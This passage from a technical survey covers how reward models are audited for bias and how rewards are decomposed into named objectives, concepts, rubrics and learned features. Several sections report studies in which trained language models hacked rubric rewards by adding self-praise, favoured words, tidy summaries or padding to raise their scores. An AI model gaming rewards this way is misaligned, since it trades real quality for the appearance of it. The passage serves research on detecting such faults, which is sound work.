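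Few real answers end with a number from 0 to 10, so *One Bias After Another* tested ordinary hedging instead. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and +U for the hedged version of either. A reward model that is capable of answering the question should then satisfy

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

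Directness may earn some reward under this ranking, but less than correctness. For example, if being correct adds 1.0 to the score and being direct adds 0.4, a hedged correct answer scores 0.6 higher than a direct wrong one. If being direct adds 1.5 instead, the direct wrong answer scores 0.5 higher.

Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher less than 1% of the time.

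A reward model's preference for direct answers would be easier to defend if it were weaker on questions the model gets wrong. The researchers therefore split the questions by whether each model could pick the right answer when no answers were hedged. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 99.7% of the questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong, so its preference barely depended on whether it could answer the question. AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference was easier to defend on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where it preferred the direct version on 84.6% of the questions it got right and 23.5% of those it got wrong.

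The same paper also tested whether reward models were calibrated. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, noted which label scored highest, and correlated this with whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. A well-calibrated model would score the high-confidence label highest mainly on questions it could answer. Skywork-Llama-8B had the strongest correlation, 0.35, even though its hedging penalty of 27.1 points was the second largest. Explicit labels and hedging phrases apparently affect scores differently, so an auditor should test both before drawing conclusions about confidence.

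### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Researchers call agreement with a correct suggestion progressive sycophancy and agreement with an incorrect one regressive sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) treats only the regressive kind as a clear error.

Older studies did not always make this distinction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for agreement in the human labels that train reward models. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Each feature φᵢ took the value +1 if it favoured answer A, −1 if it favoured B and 0 if neither. They then fitted a logistic regression:

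P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

The weight αᵢ measures how strongly feature i predicts the human choice when the other features stay the same. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also predicted that an answer would be preferred. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

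The regression controlled for truthfulness, but its agreement feature combined agreement with true beliefs and agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two. They used a language model to label the validity of each user's claim and rate how strongly each answer agreed with it. The model's judgements matched people's about 92% of the time on two test sets. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer agreed with the claim more strongly than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less strongly.

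The overall difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In Anthropic's data it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, so much of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found may have been appropriate. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was a less reassuring 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model can learn a general link between agreement and reward even from labels that reward agreement for the right reason in most cases, which is how an exempt use in the data can become a faulty proxy in the model.

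Tests of reward models themselves have found stronger effects. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and scored the replies with the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. A reply that convincingly agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the effect of agreement alone, because another preference model picked the agreeing replies as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, but they still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

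*One Bias After Another* used simpler answers, which leave less room for differences in writing quality. It added a sentence such as "I think the answer is X" to the user's question and measured how often each reward model favoured the suggested answer on questions the model could otherwise get right.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Difference in points |
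|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% | 58.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% | 40.9 |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% | −3.1 |

An ideal model would score 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes closest to the ideal when the user is right, but mainly because it agrees so readily. When the user is wrong, it also abandons a correct answer more than half the time. The difference between the columns is a better summary, since a model that always agreed would score zero. DeBERTa agrees at nearly the same rate whether the user is right or wrong.

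Some of these errors may not be sycophancy. The reward models could already answer every question in the test, so a correct suggestion should not have changed which answer they favoured. Yet Skywork-Qwen-0.6B failed to favour the correct answer 16% of the time after the user suggested it. Its scores are apparently sensitive to any change in the prompt, which could also explain part of its 43.1% agreement with wrong users. Adding an irrelevant sentence to some of the prompts would help estimate how large a part. Agreement also varied by subject, with Skywork-Llama-8B agreeing with wrong suggestions on 51.0% of the maths questions but only 11.7% of those from the set with plausible wrong answers.

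Sycophancy in a language model is weak evidence that the reward model used to train it favours sycophancy, which is a reason to test the reward model directly. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open language models, using three benchmarks. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. But a reward model that clearly preferred corrections should have reduced the behaviour, so the reward model may be part of why the sycophancy remained.

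### Comparing reward models with people

No answer key shows where exempt use ends for attributes such as tone or formatting, so Bharadwaj and colleagues used human judgement as the standard. Their rewritten pairs covered length, list-style structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. For example, one pair might present an answer about the benefits of exercise as prose and as a numbered list, while another might present it in plain words and in phrases like "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people compared each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human judgement.

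The researchers calculated two rates for each attribute:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's.

A skew above 50% is not necessarily a fault under this approach, because people may prefer the attribute too. The four reward models in the study chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often. The skew for verbose answers was 60.1%. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, and they chose the jargon-filled or vague version much more often than people did.

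Sycophancy shows why an auditor needs both rates. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, or slightly less, but disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs, a fault that the averages alone would not reveal. If people and a model each chose the flattering answer half the time, independently, they would disagree on 50% of pairs, so the models' choices matched people's only a little better than chance. The low miscalibration for structure, roughly 15%, is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two independent judges who each picked the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on only about 19% of pairs.

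The flattery in this test was praise for the user's question, such as "You're absolutely right to ask". Endorsing a wrong answer is a different behaviour, and a reward model could reward one without rewarding the other. Human judgement is also a questionable standard for sycophancy, since annotators sometimes favour it themselves. A test with known answers is safer when facts can settle the matter.

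### Building a test

The experiments above suggest a general design for a whole-model test. For each question, the auditor prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one, each with and without the attribute. The edits should change the attribute without changing the conclusion, and someone should check a sample by hand. Comparing the two correct answers, and then the two incorrect ones, shows whether the attribute affects the score when correctness is the same. Comparing a correct answer without the attribute to an incorrect answer with it shows whether the effect is large enough for a wrong answer to outscore a correct one. Hedging lowers the score, so for that attribute the auditor would compare a hedged correct answer to an unhedged incorrect one.

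To test whether the reward model favors agreement with the user, the auditor can keep the answers the same and vary whether the prompt suggests the right answer, a wrong one or none. To test for length, the auditor needs two kinds of edit, one that adds filler and one that removes needed information, because a good reward model should respond to them differently.

The basic result is a win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute scores higher. If the attribute has no systematic effect, the win rate should be close to 50%. For a win rate p̂ from n independent pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

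p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Suppose padded answers win 440 of 800 comparisons, or 55%. The 95% confidence interval is 51.6% to 58.4%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. With 100 pairs, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the interval for a single model with a 60% win rate is wider, from about 50% to 70%.

The auditor should decide how many pairs to use before running the test, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for evaluations of language models. Suppose the smallest effect worth finding is a shift from 50% to 55%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The required number of pairs is approximately

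n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / 0.05² = 784.

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the shift appears squared in the denominator, halving it to 2.5 points quadruples the required number of pairs to 3,136. By the same formula, a test with 100 pairs has 80% power to detect a shift to 64%, so it could easily miss a smaller bias. These calculations assume the pairs are independent. Ten padded versions of one answer provide much less information than padded versions of ten different answers.

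A different calculation applies when the auditor compares two accuracies, as in the GSM8K test with concise and verbose solutions. Both accuracies come from the same questions, and a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends analysing the difference on each question, whose variance is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

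The more strongly the two results are correlated, the larger their covariance and the fewer questions the auditor needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, which requires 1,028 questions for 80% power. Many calculators assume two separate groups and return the number needed in each. The paper warns that users commonly, and mistakenly, multiply that number by one minus the correlation to account for the pairing, which gives only half the questions needed.

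A win rate counts a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 5. Since a few very high scores can dominate training, the auditor should also report the average difference in score and look at the largest differences.

### What the scores leave open

Even a large, well-matched test does not show which part of the computation causes an effect. The hedging penalty could come from a part that responds to phrases like "not entirely sure", or from one that estimates whether the answer is correct and treats the hedge as evidence against it. It could also come partly from length, since the hedged sentence is seven words longer than the direct one and four of the five reward models penalised longer solutions in the maths test. Further edits, such as adding seven neutral words instead of a hedge, could rule out some explanations, but the auditor has to think of each explanation first.

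Two opposite effects can also cancel. If a reward model favours long answers about programming and short ones in conversation, its overall win rate for length could be 50%. Reporting the results by topic would reveal this, but not effects that cancel within each answer. Suppose one part of a reward model adds 0.4 points for extra detail and another subtracts 0.4 for repetition. Padding that adds trivial details and repeats itself would leave the score unchanged, and the model would pass the test. A language model trained on those scores could then learn to add trivial details without repeating itself, and gain 0.4 points.

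This is one way a test on a fixed set of answers can differ from what happens in training. In a related result, *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed only on a fixed set of audit answers can always distinguish successfully removing a bias from shifting the language model towards another one, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set. Testing the answers that the language model produces after training can resolve the ambiguity, provided the auditor also measures the other bias. Whole-model tests with matched pairs likewise cover only the attributes on the auditor's list, although automated searches can extend the list.

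The scores also reveal little about how a model represents a bias. *One Bias After Another* reports that removing a single direction from the activations of the five reward models substantially reduced length and hedging bias. The same approach failed for agreement because it could not reliably reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

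## Choosing a decomposition: named objectives, concepts and rubrics

A decomposition is easiest to understand if its parts have names from the start. Developers can train a network to predict ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, then compute the reward from those ratings, instead of training it to output one score and searching inside it for length or flattery. They can also have a language model mark each answer against a list of written criteria and add up the marks. An auditor can test every part of such a reward directly. But a part's name describes only what the developers meant it to measure, so a part called "helpfulness" can still track length.

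### ArmoRM: nineteen objectives and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built an early example called ArmoRM. They took an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and put a linear layer on top that predicts 19 ratings from the activations h:

rᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

Each objective has its own weights, which minimise the squared difference between the predicted rating and the actual one. Because the rest of the network is frozen, fitting these weights is ordinary linear regression, which ran on a CPU.

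The ratings came from several public datasets. Human annotators rated five of the objectives in HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and GPT-4 rated five in UltraFeedback (overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness). Five more concern code, one concerns safety, and three are general quality scores. No answer has all 19 ratings, so the regression skips the missing ones. Ratings carry more information than preference pairs, because two answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same preference label as two rated 2 and 3.

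A second network, the gate, reads the prompt x and outputs 19 nonnegative weights gᵢ(x) that sum to 1. Safety can therefore count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The reward is the weighted sum of the objectives, after one correction.

### What the verbosity correction removes

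Most of the objectives turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity. The gate cannot give an objective a negative weight, so nearly any mixture of them would have favoured verbose answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbosity, and R = Σ gᵢ(x)·rᵢ′

They chose each λᵢ so that the correlation between rᵢ′ and r_verbosity was zero on UltraFeedback. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. For Pearson correlation, the solution is λᵢ = Cov(rᵢ, r_verbosity) / Var(r_verbosity). Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.15, verbosity has one of 0.10, and their Pearson correlation is 0.6. Then λ = 0.6 × 0.15 / 0.10 = 0.9. Two answers that both score 0.70 for helpfulness, with verbosity scores of 0.3 and 0.5, get adjusted helpfulness scores of 0.43 and 0.25.

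The correction removes an objective's general tendency to rise with predicted verbosity across the reference data. It does this whether or not the extra length was justified, so it removes exempt use along with the proxy.

The correction can also leave length bias behind. The verbosity score predicts how HelpSteer's annotators would rate verbosity rather than counting words, so any effect of length that it misses stays in the other objectives. The right size for λ also depends on the data. The correlation between human ratings of verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in *HelpSteer* (2023) but only 0.06 in its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024). A correction fitted to one dataset could be much too strong or too weak for another.

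A zero correlation across a whole dataset can result from opposite effects on different topics cancelling out. If the corrected helpfulness score still rises with verbosity on coding prompts, and the gate gives that score a large weight there, the final reward will again favour verbose answers to those prompts. Training could lead the gate to assign such weights, because it learns from preference pairs in which longer answers tend to win.

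*Reward Bias Substitution* found this kind of gap in another length correction, which fits a curve to score against length and subtracts it from the score. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models scored them. On general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and on maths problems it rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlation matters more for it. The experiment did not include ArmoRM, but ArmoRM's correction also aims for zero correlation over a pooled dataset.

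### Concept-bottleneck reward models

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues tried to fix some of ArmoRM's weaknesses. They objected that several of its objectives overlap, its ratings are unevenly spread across datasets, and its frozen network had already learned from the same preference data. They also pointed out that nobody had checked how accurately ArmoRM predicted each objective.

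Their model predicts ten concepts from the prompt and answer: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. It then computes the reward from the concepts alone:

r = Σ wₖ(x)·cₖ

The concept scores cₖ are the "bottleneck", since information about the answer can reach the reward only through them. As in ArmoRM, the weights depend on the prompt, but here they can be negative. The model represents each concept score as a normal distribution and predicts its mean and variance, so it also estimates how uncertain each score is. Training minimises the errors on preferences and concepts together.

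Concept labels are expensive. UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts with four answers each, which makes about 384,000 pairs. Asking which answer in each pair is better on each of ten concepts would take 3.8 million labels. Laguna and colleagues therefore bought labels in batches and chose the ones with the highest expected information gain. Let p be the predicted probability that the first answer is better on some concept, and let H be entropy. The gain from buying that label is

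H(average p) − average H(p),

where the averages are over different versions of the model that fit the data so far.

Suppose the average prediction is 0.5. If every version predicts 0.5, they all agree that either outcome is equally likely, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half the versions predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05, each is confident but half must be wrong. The gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, so this label is worth collecting.

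In the experiments, this rule improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than picking labels at random, picking the most uncertain ones, or weighing uncertainty against influence on the reward. Accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same under all four rules. An auditor therefore can't judge whether a reward model's concept scores are accurate from how well it predicts preferences.

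The task in this experiment was easier than real reward modeling, because Laguna and colleagues computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of concept labels supplied by GPT-4o. The ten concepts accounted for every preference by construction. The experiment does not test whether ten concepts can account for what people prefer.

### How a proxy survives behind a good name

A named score can contain a proxy simply because it accurately predicts the marks of raters who favoured long answers.

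Even with perfect labels, a concept score can carry information that its name does not cover. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the correctness score equals an answer's true quality q, and the helpfulness score equals q + 0.05L, where L is the answer's length in hundreds of words. Both scores could match human ratings closely. But a model that gives helpfulness a weight of 11 and correctness a weight of −10 produces a reward of

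11(q + 0.05L) − 10q = q + 0.55L.

The weights have turned small traces of length in one score into a large reward for length, even though every score is labeled correctly. Weights this extreme are unlikely, but near-duplicate scores are common. In *HelpSteer2*, human ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94. ArmoRM's gate rules out negative weights, which prevents this kind of amplification, although its verbosity correction does subtract one score from another.

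*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the true concepts would allow:

Λ = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with true concepts, 0)

If someone who knew the true value of every concept could predict at most 80% of preferences, a model that predicts 84% must be getting information from somewhere else, and Λ, the excess over that limit, is 4 points. A Λ of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a model with poor concept scores can leak and still stay below the limit. Leakage can also make accuracy fall when a person replaces a predicted concept with its correct value, because the replacement deletes the extra information.

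One countermeasure is to round each concept to yes or no before computing the reward, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Ten yes-or-no values can hold at most ten bits, far less than ten decimal numbers. But rounding discards real differences of degree, and a concept can still leak information about length if long answers cross the threshold more easily than short ones.

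### Rubric rewards

A rubric's criteria are often specific to one prompt. A language model acting as a judge marks each one, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write this as

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ·s(cₖ, x, y),

where s is the mark that answer y receives on criterion cₖ. Developers usually divide by the total weight so that the reward lies between 0 and 1. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for naming two warning signs, 3 for advising the user to see a doctor and 2 for not inventing a dose. An answer that names the signs and invents nothing, but does not mention a doctor, scores 7/10.

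This decomposition is exact, and anyone can read or edit its parts. Developers normally write the rubric before training, but researchers can also extract one from an existing reward model. The judge is still a neural network, so the decomposition stops at the individual scores, and the rubric won't show a bias in how the judge assigns them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such biases by deliberately adding them to the reward used to train a 4-billion-parameter language model. They increased the reward by 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On an instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116, the format at step 301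 and self-praise at step 478. This order matched how often each feature had accompanied good answers early in training. Favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was much less common. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that models exploit a proxy sooner when it is more closely associated with real quality.

### A rubric that rewards length without mentioning it

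In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated scoring errors from faults in the rubric itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and used three frontier models to check the judge's scores.

Marking errors were a serious problem with the weak judge. Of the medical criteria it newly marked as met at each checkpoint, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, crediting claims the answer only implied, and accepting anything on the right topic.

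The rubric caused a different problem, which remained with the strong judge. When the three frontier models compared answers using the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
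|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to avoid errors or other unwanted content had 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid, since a rubric's author can list the facts that an answer should include but not all the ways in which it might mislead.

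Adding text to an answer can usually raise its score on presence criteria, and adding too much carries little penalty. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Across training stages on the same prompt, answer length had a correlation of 0.53 with the presence criteria and almost none with the absence criteria.

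The weighted sum of the criteria can act as a length proxy even if no single criterion is one, so an auditor who read them one at a time could approve them all. Some of the extra length was exempt because the answers became more complete, but the losses in accuracy and relevance suggest that much of it was not.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not vary the balance of criteria, so they describe the link between presence criteria and length as a correlation. In the comparison without rubrics, the instructions told judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This may have increased the preference for the original model. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with human-written rubrics and a less extreme balance (76.1% presence and 22.5% absence), the same models showed a milder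 version of the pattern, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

Language models can also exploit generic criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a model can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. In their medical experiment, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline but did not stop it. This method works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time, so Yang and colleagues also tested dropping similar criteria as a group.

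### Splitting a reward to reduce sycophancy

Developers can also split a reward by type of failure. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) does this for sycophancy. Each training prompt includes some evidence and an opinion that the user asserts with a show of authority. The evidence supports the user's opinion in half of the prompts and contradicts it in the rest. The reward compares the language model's answer, y, with b, its answer to the same evidence without the pressure.

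A separate model estimates E(a, c), the probability that text a implies text c, and K(a, c), the probability that a contradicts c. In the table, o is the user's opinion. The last column shows what happened when Mohsin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without each term.

| Term | Formula | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − K(b, y) | Drift under pressure rises from 0.03 to 0.15 |
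| Context fidelity | E(b, y) | Faithfulness to the evidence falls from 0.18 to 0.09 |
| Position consistency | E(b, y) − K(b, y) if the evidence contradicts the user, otherwise 0 | Difference between answers to opposing evidence falls from 0.42 to 0.24 |
| Agreement penalty | −[1 if y hedges, otherwise 0] − E(o, y) | Generic agreement rises from 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Factual correctness (maths and physics only) | E(b, y) | Faithfulness to the evidence falls from 0.18 to 0.15 |

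Removing a term mostly worsened the measure designed to match it, and Mohsin and colleagues take this as evidence that the terms control independent behaviours. However, the formulas are less independent than the terms' names suggest, because factual correctness is the same quantity as context fidelity, and position consistency equals context fidelity plus pressure resistance minus 1. Apart from the agreement penalty, the terms therefore combine just two measurements, weighting them more heavily on some prompts than on others. The evaluation and the reward also used the same model to detect implication and contradiction, so some of the match between terms and measures was to be expected.

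The benefit of the pressure term is also smaller than it appears in the table. The model's drift under pressure was 0.03 before any of this training. A preparatory round of fine-tuning raised it to 0.14, and training with the full reward brought it back down.

An outside test gives better evidence that the method works. In this test, users suggested a wrong answer, which was a form of pressure absent from the training data. Sycophancy fell by about 16 percentage points in each of five language models, including a drop from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Two other forms of sycophancy, accepting a user's faulty framing and siding with the user on moral questions, did not improve, and no term in the reward measured either of them.

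The agreement penalty also does not distinguish exempt agreement from faulty agreement. It subtracts E(o, y) even when the evidence supports the user, so an answer that correctly agrees gains points for fidelity but loses some for agreement. Applying the penalty only when the evidence contradicts the user would avoid this.

### Arguments for and against named parts

Named parts are useful mainly because an auditor can test them without first working out what they mean. To check ArmoRM for length bias, the auditor can pad an answer and see which of the 19 scores rise. If the helpfulness score rises, the auditor knows that it is biased toward length. Using named parts also need not make a reward model less accurate. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model of the same size, although ArmoRM had also learned from many additional ratings.

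The drawbacks are effort and limited coverage. Someone has to label every concept or write criteria for every prompt, and if a language model does this, its biases enter the labels. The design also has to be in place before training. An auditor can fit named objectives to the activations of an existing reward model, as Wang and colleagues did, but this shows only that the activations contain the information. The original reward head may not use it.

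A list of names also doesn't cover everything that affects a preference. In *HelpSteer*, the other named attributes together accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. Some of the remaining 27% is presumably noise, but some may come from qualities that nobody asked the annotators to rate. Neither ArmoRM's 19 objectives nor the ten concepts of Laguna and colleagues include a confident tone or agreement with the user. If a model that uses either list rewards flattery, the reward will appear under another name, such as helpfulness, and an auditor who trusts the names will miss it.

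## Choosing a decomposition: learned directions and sparse features

Developers can let an algorithm divide a reward model's activations into parts and then work out what each part means, instead of naming the parts of the reward in advance. This doesn't require ratings or rubrics, and an auditor can often do it with a finished model. But the parts may not match concepts that a person would recognise, such as length or flattery.

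### Directions from principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to summarise data made up of long lists of numbers. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first that covers the most remaining variation, and so on. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied it to 550,000 preference pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one:

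Δ = h(chosen) − h(rejected)

PCA on these differences gives one direction uᵢ for each activation in the vector h, or 4,096 directions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each direction can serve as a reward head that scores an answer as uᵢ·h. Luo and colleagues call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

The same directions can split an existing reward head w without any error, because together they cover the whole activation space:

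w·h = Σ (w·uᵢ)(uᵢ·h)

Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 heads on five categories of preference, using the activations of a 2-billion-parameter reward model. One head ranked 96.4% of the humour pairs and 79.8% of the user-friendliness pairs correctly. These were the highest scores in both categories, though another head tied with it on user-friendliness. A conventional head trained on the same data scored 69.0% and 50.6%. Choosing the best of 100 heads on a test of 80-odd pairs inflates these figures only somewhat. If all 100 heads ranked pairs at random, the best would score about 65%, even if each head were scored in whichever direction gave the better result.

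They also combined the heads, using five example pairs from each category to set the weights. Average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for the conventional head. But 100 random directions combined in the same way reached up to 84.8%, so most of the gain may come from having many heads to weight, whatever their directions.

### Why these directions need not match concepts

The directions PCA finds depend little on which answer won. Swapping the labels on a pair turns its difference Δ into −Δ, which lies along the same line. Luo and colleagues also assume that the differences average zero, and centring the data to ensure this removes the average difference between winners and losers. The directions therefore describe how two answers to a prompt tend to differ, and an auditor has to find out separately which end of each direction people prefer.

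Luo and colleagues derive what they call an approximate link between PCA and ordinary reward training, but the link is weaker than they suggest. For small scores, log sigmoid(x) ≈ −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8. With centred data the x/2 term averages zero, so among heads of equal length, training would favour the one along which answers vary least, which PCA ranks last. But in their tests the first PCA direction had the best overall accuracy of any single head. This may be because the activations came from models already trained to predict rewards, in which the largest differences between answers are likely to be differences in reward.

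Requiring right angles also causes trouble. Suppose answers differ in length and in useful detail, each with a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. PCA returns these two directions:

- (length + detail)/√2, with a variance of 1.6
- (length − detail)/√2, with a variance of 0.4

The first is high for long, detailed answers and the second for long answers with little detail. Their correlations with length are 0.89 and 0.45, so an auditor who ranked them by that correlation would suspect the first, although the second is closer to a measure of padding.

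Single heads also covered several concepts in the experiments. The head that did best on humour also tied for best on user-friendliness, and another was best at both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the heads by hand to see what each measures.

Finally, a layer can have no more perpendicular directions than it has activations. A network can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap and only a few concepts are active at once, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow for this.

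### The reward weight of a sparse feature

An SAE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features, so a linear reward head gives each feature a fixed reward weight. Let fᵢ be the value of feature i, dᵢ its direction, b_dec the decoder's constant offset and e the reconstruction error, whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Substituting h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec + e into the reward head gives

r = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·e + constant.

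An auditor can calculate the reward weight w·dᵢ without running the model on any text. The feature's contribution to an answer's score is this weight times fᵢ.

In this example, a tiny model has three activations, a reward head w = (2, 1, −1), no constants and two features. The table shows how the features affect two answers, A and B.

| Feature | Direction | Reward weight | Value in A | Value in B | Points for A | Points for B |
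|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Length | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Total | | | | | 2.7 | 3.1 |

B wins by 0.4 points in the feature decomposition. It loses 1.0 for its working and gains 1.4 for its length, so it would have lost without the length feature.

The formula works only if the SAE reads the same activations as the reward head. Most published SAEs read a middle layer, and the layers above it are not linear, so a middle-layer feature has no fixed reward weight and its effect can change from one answer to the next. An auditor has to measure that effect by changing the feature and rerunning the rest of the model.

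### SARM: a reward model built on features

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper came out in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, avoid this problem by discarding the later layers. They call their design SARM, for Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model. They build and adjust it in four steps:

1. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama language model, using 50 million sequences of web text. They take activations only from the last token of each sentence, which they expect to reflect the sentence as a whole.
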